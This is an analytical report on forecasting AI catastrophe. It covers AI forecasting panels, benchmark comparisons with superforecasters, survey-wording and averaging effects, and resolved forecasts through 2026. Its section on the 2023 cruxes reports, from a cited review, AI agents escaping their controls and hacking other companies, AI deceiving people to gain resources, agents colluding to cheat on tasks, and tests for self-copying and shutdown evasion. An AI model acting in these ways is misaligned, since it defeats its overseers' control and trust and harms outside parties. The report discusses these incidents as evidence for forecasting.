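AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability, and includes no more than one from each model family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO publishes the unweighted median of their forecasts. It uses the 10% threshold for catastrophes and counts a catastrophe as AI-caused if AI was the proximate cause.

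| Catastrophe happens | AI-caused | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median implies that the other two were both between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the four estimates were broadly similar. Opus 5's was closer to the 2% median among human experts on LEAP.

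The models' estimates of catastrophe were higher than the experts' almost entirely because their estimates for AI-caused catastrophe were higher. LEAP's experts gave a median probability of 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Subtracting their medians for AI-caused catastrophe leaves about 2.2% and 5% for other causes, compared with 2.5% and 6.7% for the models. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but the remainders are close, while the models' estimates for AI-caused catastrophe are two and a half to three times the experts'.

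One possible reason is that the models' forecasts are based on faster progress. Their figures for 2050 and 2100 are slightly above the 5% and 10% that LEAP's experts gave on the assumption of rapid progress to 2030. But the models' figure for 2030 is only about half the experts' figure in the same scenario, so this explanation fits the later dates better.

AIRO also tests how the forecasts depend on AI capabilities. Each model predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts catastrophe assuming the score is higher or lower than its median prediction. In September the models' median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model instead assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one in four chance of being exceeded, the forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the models. That would raise the published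 0.47% to about 0.67%.

A 42% rise is large for a moderate surprise over half a year. LEAP's experts more than tripled their 2030 estimate when they assumed rapid progress, but that scenario was a much bigger change.

The answers can also be checked for consistency. A model's two conditional forecasts should average to its unconditional one, because scores above and below its median prediction are, by definition, equally likely in its view. A model that gives 0.47% overall and 0.6% after a high score should give 0.34% after a low one. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they had not fully understood the task. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

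Even a good conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election, which could be true because a bad economy helps them win. Likewise, a high capability score in March 2027 might reflect fierce competition between AI companies, and some of the extra risk could come from the competition. A government that wanted to know the effect of slowing AI down would need a causal forecast. To study how well AI can make such forecasts, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

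### How good AI forecasters are

The main reason to take AIRO seriously is that AI has become good at ordinary forecasting. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute also runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites, which no AI system had done before. Those questions often need judgement about one-off events, while the benchmark's other questions are about data series such as share prices, where a computer's ability to look things up quickly helps more.

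Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, and that the superforecasters made few updates and worked largely alone, although forecasters are known to do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 results and that this becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

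In more recent forecasts on Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. These contests are more convincing than studies that test AI on questions whose answers are already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions claims of parity from such studies because information about the outcome can leak into the test. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026, de Neufville thought they were close, and AI systems held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

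But AIRO does not use the systems that won these contests. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. AIRO chooses its four models for general ability instead of forecasting skill, and gives them a simpler research tool. Alexander puts general models about six months behind the specialised systems, a gap that should close quickly. The choice of system still matters. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 AI entrants scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

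Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems do well by copying market prices. On ForecastBench's questions from prediction sites, forecasters can see the current price, and an earlier model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August 2026. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none reliably beat the price, including the superforecasters' median. Parity on these questions may therefore mean that people and machines both stayed close to a good price, and it is weaker evidence of how either would do without one.

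### Human opinion and distant dates

There is no well-tested market price for an AI catastrophe in 2050. The models instead have human opinion, in their training data and in the web pages they read before answering. They can easily find the XPT, LEAP and the estimates of well-known researchers. If they rely on these published numbers as GPT-4.5 relied on market prices, AIRO is partly a new average of the same human judgements and should not count as independent evidence for them. Three of the four models gave at least twice LEAP's 2% for 2050, so they don't simply repeat it, but they could be blending it with the higher estimates of people who worry more.

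The models are not independent of each other either. Two companies built all four, probably from much of the same text, and both also train their models in how to talk about AI risk. That training could push the forecasts up or down, and if it pushes all four the same way, taking the median won't remove the error.

The good results also come from questions that resolve soon. ForecastBench can rank a system 50 days after its developer enters it, and 2050 is more than 170 times as far away. AI progress has been an exception to forecasters' general success. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics) by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. If the models in AIRO also underestimate AI progress,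 their conditional forecasts suggest that their estimates of catastrophe are too low.

One advantage of AIRO over a survey is that its models answer every week, so researchers can look for predictable drift without waiting until 2050. If the 2050 figure rose after almost every release of a more capable model, the earlier forecasts probably broke the rule of expected revision by leaving out expected progress.

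The test is harder to apply because the forecasters change too. New models enter AIRO when they reach the top of the capabilities index. Suppose the two middle forecasts for 2050 were both 6%, and a new model that gave 7% replaced Opus 5. The published figure would rise to 6.5% even if nothing in the world had changed. To distinguish a change in the risk from a change in the panel, the institute would have to keep collecting forecasts from the old models for a while after the new ones arrive.

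## How wording, scale and averaging change small probabilities

Asking the question differently or averaging the answers another way can also change an estimate, even when neither the world nor the panel has changed.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public the extinction questions. The tournament's full report describes this group as 912 college graduates. When the institute asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

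The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the probability of each risk as "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Ratio |
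|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, the first AI estimate amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270 deaths. AI's median changed much less relative to the median for all causes, from 40% of it in the first format to 50% in the second. Respondents may have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats but very little idea of how large any of them is. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000.

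Familiar examples can improve an estimate. In the same interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to one in 70,000, close to the actual chance of about one in 50,000.

But examples can also influence people's answers. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that was left. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely" and picked a number from the list to express it. Percentages have the same problem, since someone who means "extremely unlikely" may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. The experiment is strong evidence that the public's estimates are unstable, but it doesn't show that the lower ones are right.

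It also changed the format and the examples at the same time. To separate their effects, researchers could show the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), or ask for odds after showing only common events, such as the roll of a die.

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be less sensitive to the format, because superforecasters use probabilities constantly and many of the experts had settled views before the tournament. The XPT asked both groups in the same way, so its format could have raised or lowered both groups' estimates, but it can't explain the gap between them unless it affected one group more. Karger described early results from a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events. Only a few hundred people had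 taken part by then, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold.

### Hedges and zeros

Practised forecasters also struggle with very small numbers, as the 2023 sceptics' notes on their forecasts show. The sceptic whose forecast was about a hundred times what Carlsmith's premises implied had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0% and felt that so many significant digits were inappropriate, neither of which is a reason to think AI is dangerous. Another doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher.

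The sceptic who began at one in 100 million wrote of "endlessly arguing with myself" over how many zeros should follow the decimal point. This person finally removed one zero, which raised the forecast tenfold, but Rosenberg and colleagues' table lists the change as a downward revision. Another sceptic made a typing error and described the mistaken forecast as one in ten million, but the table gives it as 0.0000001%, which is one in a billion. Someone probably read a probability as a percentage, a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice with seven decimal places.

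When estimates are near zero, hedges and mistakes mostly push them up, because they can't fall much further. If 99 people believe that a risk is one in a million and one person types 10% by accident, the group's mean is about 0.1%, a thousand times what the other 99 believe.

Asking people about an unlikely catastrophe may also raise their estimate of its probability. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and otherwise tend to ignore it.

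A forecaster might even inflate a number on purpose, because they think missing a real threat is worse than raising a false alarm. Karger et al. discuss a proposal to score forecasts this way, with larger penalties for estimates that are too low. They reject it even when policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, and would rather educate the policymakers than distort the forecasts. This seems right, because readers can't tell how much a forecaster has raised an estimate out of caution.

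They also suggest asking the question in reverse. The researcher supplies the probabilities, such as 25%, 1% and 0.1%, and the forecaster says what death toll from a given cause would be that unlikely. Forecasters then don't have to decide how many zeros to put in a small probability.

For unlikely events that do resolve, they prefer logarithmic scoring. If such an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same penalty under the version of the Brier score they use (1.96 and 2.00, where 2 is the worst possible). The logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, so the second forecast gets twice the penalty.

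### Three averages of the same forecasts

The eleven sceptics' final forecasts for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 2%, 1.1%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.07%, 0.02%, and 0.0001% twice. The median is 0.12%. The mean is 0.46%, nearly four times as high, and the 2% forecast accounts for 39% of it. The geometric mean, the eleventh root of the forecasts' product, is about 0.06%.

These averages respond to different people. The table shows what happens to each if a few of the forecasts change.

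| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final forecasts | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.060% |
| The highest forecast becomes 20% | 2.1% | 0.12% | 0.074% |
| The highest forecaster drops out | 0.31% | 0.11% | 0.042% |
| The two lowest become 0.000001% | 0.46% | 0.12% | 0.026% |

The choice of average also changes how far apart the two groups appear. The concerned group had a mean of 23.8%, a median of 20% and a geometric mean of about 18%. Its estimate was about 50 times the sceptics' by the mean, 170 times by the median and 300 times by the geometric mean.

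In percentage points, the gap hardly depends on which average is used. It is 23 points by the mean, 20 by the median and 18 by the geometric mean. How much two groups seem to have converged can also depend on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT's AI experts started at 6% for extinction caused by AI and finished at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap more than halved in points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8.

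The mean is the right average for someone who has to act on a single probability and considers each forecaster equally likely to be right. Giving each of the eleven sceptics a one in eleven chance of being right produces the mean, 0.46%. Rheingans-Yoo applied the same reasoning to betting odds. However, one careless or exaggerated answer can dominate the mean.

The median better describes what a typical member of the group believes, and a typing error will rarely change it much. But it doesn't reflect how worried the more worried members are. If the five sceptics with the highest estimates had all said 50%, the median would still have been 0.12%.

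Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of odds to combine two people's probabilities for a crux, because they considered probabilities more multiplicative than additive. Odds are necessary because the geometric means of the plain probabilities that an event will and won't happen can total less than 100%. If two people forecast 1% and 25% for an event, the geometric mean is 5%. Their probabilities of it not happening are 99% and 75%, with a geometric mean of 86%, so the total is only 91%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 5.5% and 94.5%.

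The geometric mean suits forecasters of similar skill who have reasons for choosing 0.0001% over 0.01%. The sceptic who argued over the zeros had no such reasons, yet removing the last zero from that estimate raised the group's geometric mean by 23%, with no visible effect on the mean or the median. A single answer of 0% would have made the geometric mean zero. For the sceptics, the median is a fair summary of opinion and the mean is a better guide to action. The geometric mean depends too heavily on the digits that people had least reason to choose.

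### Answers that contradict each other

Researchers can't check a forecast for 2100 against the outcome, but they can check whether a person's answers are compatible. The test is the one that exposed the mistake in Hickman's cyberattack example, that the risk from one event can't be larger than the total:

P(event) × P(catastrophe given event) ≤ P(catastrophe)

In the 2023 debate, six sets of answers still failed this test after the organisers had asked participants to revise, so more may have failed at first. In all, including the sets that implied complete certainty, the organisers dropped 2% of the answers. They considered this share consistent with careful people making a few honest mistakes.

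The test is hardest to pass for people with very low forecasts. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.0001% and the chance of some event at 1% can't consistently put the risk above 0.01% if the event happens, however shocking it would be. This may be why four of the dropped sets concerned the same question, whether superforecasters would become much more worried. The sceptics' median answers were a 5% chance that this would happen and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it did. Anyone who gave both answers needed an overall forecast of at least 0.05%, and three of the eleven sceptics had final forecasts below that.

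The test detects few inconsistencies when the event is unlikely. A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of the event at 0.25% can give any conditional risk up to 40% and still pass. Some sets of answers will also pass by luck, and a person who answered 0% to everything would always pass.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends similar checks for a mistake people make when they judge a whole and its parts separately. They may give war in the next three years a lower probability than war in just one of those years, or consider war in a particular region more likely than war anywhere in the world. A study would therefore get a lower estimate by asking only about the whole than by asking only about the parts.

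### Forecasting the panel instead of the world

In LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. They then estimated what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

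Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), and a critic who writes as titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes differs from a probability, since a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

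Suppose an expert really does think that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 85% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

So an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 35%. That is the best answer because LEAP scored answers by squared error, which rewards giving the mean of the possible shares. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median share, which is 20% here because the expert thinks rapid progress probably won't happen.

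Inferring an expert's belief from their answer is just as uncertain. If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23%, the implied chance of rapid progress would be (23 − 20) / (85 − 20), or about 5%. An expert who trusted the panel more, and expected shares of 90% and 10% instead of 85% and 20%, would give the same answer if they put the chance of rapid progress at about 16%.

Nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as written. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. The institute's footnote described another question, which titotal interpreted as the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't, would answer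 that question with 36%.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended the question, arguing that the panel's votes in 2030 will give a definite answer, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. Karger also argued that asking about the panel is useful when a respondent is stubborn, because someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still predict accurately what others will say.

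titotal replied that one number can't separate what people expect from AI and what they expect from the panel, and suggested asking for the probability directly as well as asking a question that can be scored. That would solve the problem at the cost of one more question. Both sides agreed that the mistake, in one question of 18, left the report's main findings standing.

The error would have mattered more to anyone who used the 23% in a further calculation. The panel's 2026 median estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress. If all progress that isn't rapid is treated as slow, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%, and a 5% chance gives 2.4%.

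Bouchard originally objected to the options because even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Anyone who expected less still had to treat that scenario as "slow progress", which may have made the faster scenarios seem more reasonable.

### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

Most of these methods give every forecaster the same weight, as a Delphi panel usually does. Risk analysts sometimes give more weight to people who do well on test questions. They most often use the mathematician Roger Cooke's method, which they have applied to nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

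Each expert first answers about ten questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% above the highest value. A statistical test gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst multiplies this probability by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges were, so that experts don't gain by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts who score below a cutoff are usually ignored.

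The weights can differ greatly. Suppose that on ten questions, five of the true answers fall in each of Ruth's two middle bands. For Omar, three fall below his lowest value, two in each middle band and three above his highest. Ruth scores about 0.55 on the test and Omar about 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, Ruth's weight is roughly 300 times Omar's.

An analyst studying volcanoes can take test questions from past eruptions, but there are no past AI catastrophes to use. The closest substitutes are short-range questions about AI and other risks. Only 38 of the XPT's short-range questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall. Weighting the two groups by their accuracy on these questions would give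 them roughly equal weight, which would do little to settle whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is the better estimate.

Such questions also cover much shorter periods than forecasts of catastrophe from AI. Rosenberg and colleagues note that the average question was open for 214 days in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters. They also cite a study by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts did better than simple base rates over 25 years on some types of question, though they did much worse than over periods of two years or less.

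Even a long list of good test questions would show little about how well a person estimates tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about forecasters' track records. Cooke's method checks only whether about one in ten true answers falls outside the person's range.

Karger hopes to make progress by asking about rare events whose frequency researchers already know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Harder questions could follow, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, which can only partly be judged from the present rate. These questions would test how well people handle small numbers, but not what they understand about AI.

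Forecasters could also train in simulated worlds, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes, some with steady trends and others with exponential change. The researchers would know the answers, so they could use the same exercises as tests. But Karger and his co-authors warn that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer a skill from one subject to another, even when the two look very similar.

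## What resolved forecasts show

Nobody can score an extinction forecast for 2100 yet, but the same forecasters also answered shorter-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions (counting each date separately) had resolved. They covered AI benchmarks, clean energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Other forecasts of AI progress have resolved since, and some of the events the 2023 debaters chose as cruxes may already have happened.

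### The XPT's first 38 answers

Superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts forecasting in their own field, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The public's average accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

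Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. This gives some support to the sceptics' habit of assuming that the world changes slowly, although forecasters with that habit would do well on questions like these whoever is right about AI.

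The habit led to poor forecasts about AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
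| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off every time. The four results are far from independent, since anyone who expected fast progress on one test would have expected it on the others. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would raise that to about 65 to 1.

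The largest error was on the Olympiad. In 2022 the superforecasters' median year for an AI gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. When Rosenberg and colleagues wrote up the 2023 debate, they used these two dates as an example of how often the groups agreed about short-term developments. The dates were five years apart, and the superforecasters' was ten years too late.

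Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology, where change was slow. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes. The experts' median was 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters were more accurate on these questions because they expected less change than the experts, but the same tendency made them less accurate on AI.

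Participants' overall accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. The institute divided them into four groups by accuracy and found no consistent pattern in their estimates for 2100. This isn't surprising, because a score that combines questions about hydrogen prices and mathematics benchmarks couldn't reveal much about who understands AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but four closely related results are too few to rank individual forecasters.

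### Other forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before the XPT. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins. The Metaculus community and Steinhardt did best. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their forecasts, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

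Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

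Todd expected faster progress than most people, but AI still exceeded his forecasts on two benchmarks. When he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

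He gives two reasons for these mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also thought about scores in the wrong units. If a score doubles in a fixed time, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%. Someone who sees the two-point gain from 2% to 4% and expects the same gain from 10% will predict 12% instead of 20%.

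The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematical research. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

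Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60%. This was described in the post as fairly close to the best known score of 66.3%, but a later correction raised that score to 72.6%. People can evidently forecast AI well over a single year, at least on some tests, though the misses highlighted here were all underestimates.

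Forecasts about the economy have done better. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there has been little. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its very fast timeline, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion that month on an annual basis.

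Todd chose which forecasts to review, and most of the misses come from one fast trend, so counting the misses overstates the evidence. Still, the pattern fits part of the argument for slow adoption. AI's abilities grew much faster than forecasters expected, but its effects on the wider economy so far have been about as small as they expected.

### How LEAP's forecasters changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked LEAP's panellists how likely AI is to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. It asked first in wave 1 (summer 2025) and again in wave 8 (April and May 2026). Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

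| Mean expected level in 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These figures cover only people who answered both times. The superforecasters moved twice as far as the experts, which cut the gap between the two groups roughly in half. The level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. However, about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

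On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028 and the experts' was 2030. The superforecasters expected AI to manage tasks of 3.5 hours at the same success rate by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed three weeks later.

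Even while expecting more from AI, about 70% of the superforecasters thought its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The Richter scale measures the size of an effect, not whether it is good or bad, so a forecaster could raise an answer from 7 to 9 without becoming more worried about catastrophe.

### The 2023 cruxes in late 2026

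The debaters' short-range cruxes run until 2030, so most can't have a final answer yet. The table shows the current status of six, along with each group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: if yes / if no | Concerned: if yes / if no | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% | Open, and open to dispute |
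| XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% | Open |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% | Open, with two apparently no less worried |
| Most people who have studied alignment closely accept a solution in principle | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 23.8% | Open, with no sign of one |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% / 17.8% | May have happened |
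| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% | Appears to have happened |

The mathematics question shows how little some impressive events can matter to this disagreement. The sceptics gave the event a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%, so both should have been surprised that it happened by 2026. But the median sceptic had said it would barely change their estimate of the risk, and the median concerned participant had said it would slightly lower theirs.

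The question about dangerous abilities matters more because it was the best shared crux in the debate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review written a year after the book of that name, reports that AI agents inside OpenAI began to escape their controls in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. In July some of them hacked other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, AI deceived people to get what it needed. The review also describes groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

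These incidents are strong evidence for one of the three abilities, acquiring resources. The evidence on evading shutdown is weaker because, by the same account, the groups of agents were repeatedly wiped out and new ones had to start again. The crux also requires METR or a similar group to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, and an incident alone doesn't meet that requirement. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may feel the question is nearly settled, while a sceptic can reasonably wait for a formal finding.

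A formal finding might not end the argument either. In 2023 James, one of the sceptics, pointed out that the abilities might exist only in a very weak form, that the criteria don't require anyone to be harmed, and that a positive finding would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. Some concerned participants had expected a positive test to be reassuring, but the 2026 incidents are less so, because the agents showed their abilities outside any test. Yudkowsky and colleagues say OpenAI did not disclose the problem until the end of July.

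An unresolved crux should still affect a forecast if its probability has changed. The median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it were made. If the incidents have persuaded such a person that the finding has a 50% chance of being made by 2030, their estimate should already be about 0.55%, which is more than five times the old figure but still far below the concerned group's 20%.

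The incidents are also relevant to the question about disabling an AI system that seeks power. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. Whether it has happened depends partly on whether shutting down a group of running agents counts as disabling the system itself.

Superforecasters show no sign yet of meeting the second crux, which requires their median forecast for extinction to reach 5%. They have raised their forecasts of AI's effects, but in LEAP's ninth wave even the experts gave only a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe at the 10% threshold, a much broader event than extinction. If the crux has not been met in 2030, the median sceptic would lower their estimate to 0.02%.

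The five alignment researchers in the third crux are Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. In September 2026, Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In a November interview with Christiano, Patel summarised his view as a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows development (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). According to Mowshowitz, Christiano also sees a 50% chance of a disastrous end if companies press ahead as fast as they can (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

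Neither number is a direct test of the crux, because the first is about when dangerous systems might exist, not whether they would do harm, and the second assumes that nobody slows down. But someone who had halved his estimate would be unlikely to talk this way. Soares doesn't seem to have become less worried either. In the 2025 essay, he, Bensinger and their colleagues call extinction the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods, and the 2026 review includes a call for "all hands on deck". If neither man halves his estimate, the crux can come true only if Nanda, Ngo and Shah all halve theirs.

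Christiano also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, so a widely accepted solution to alignment still seems far off.

### What faster progress changes

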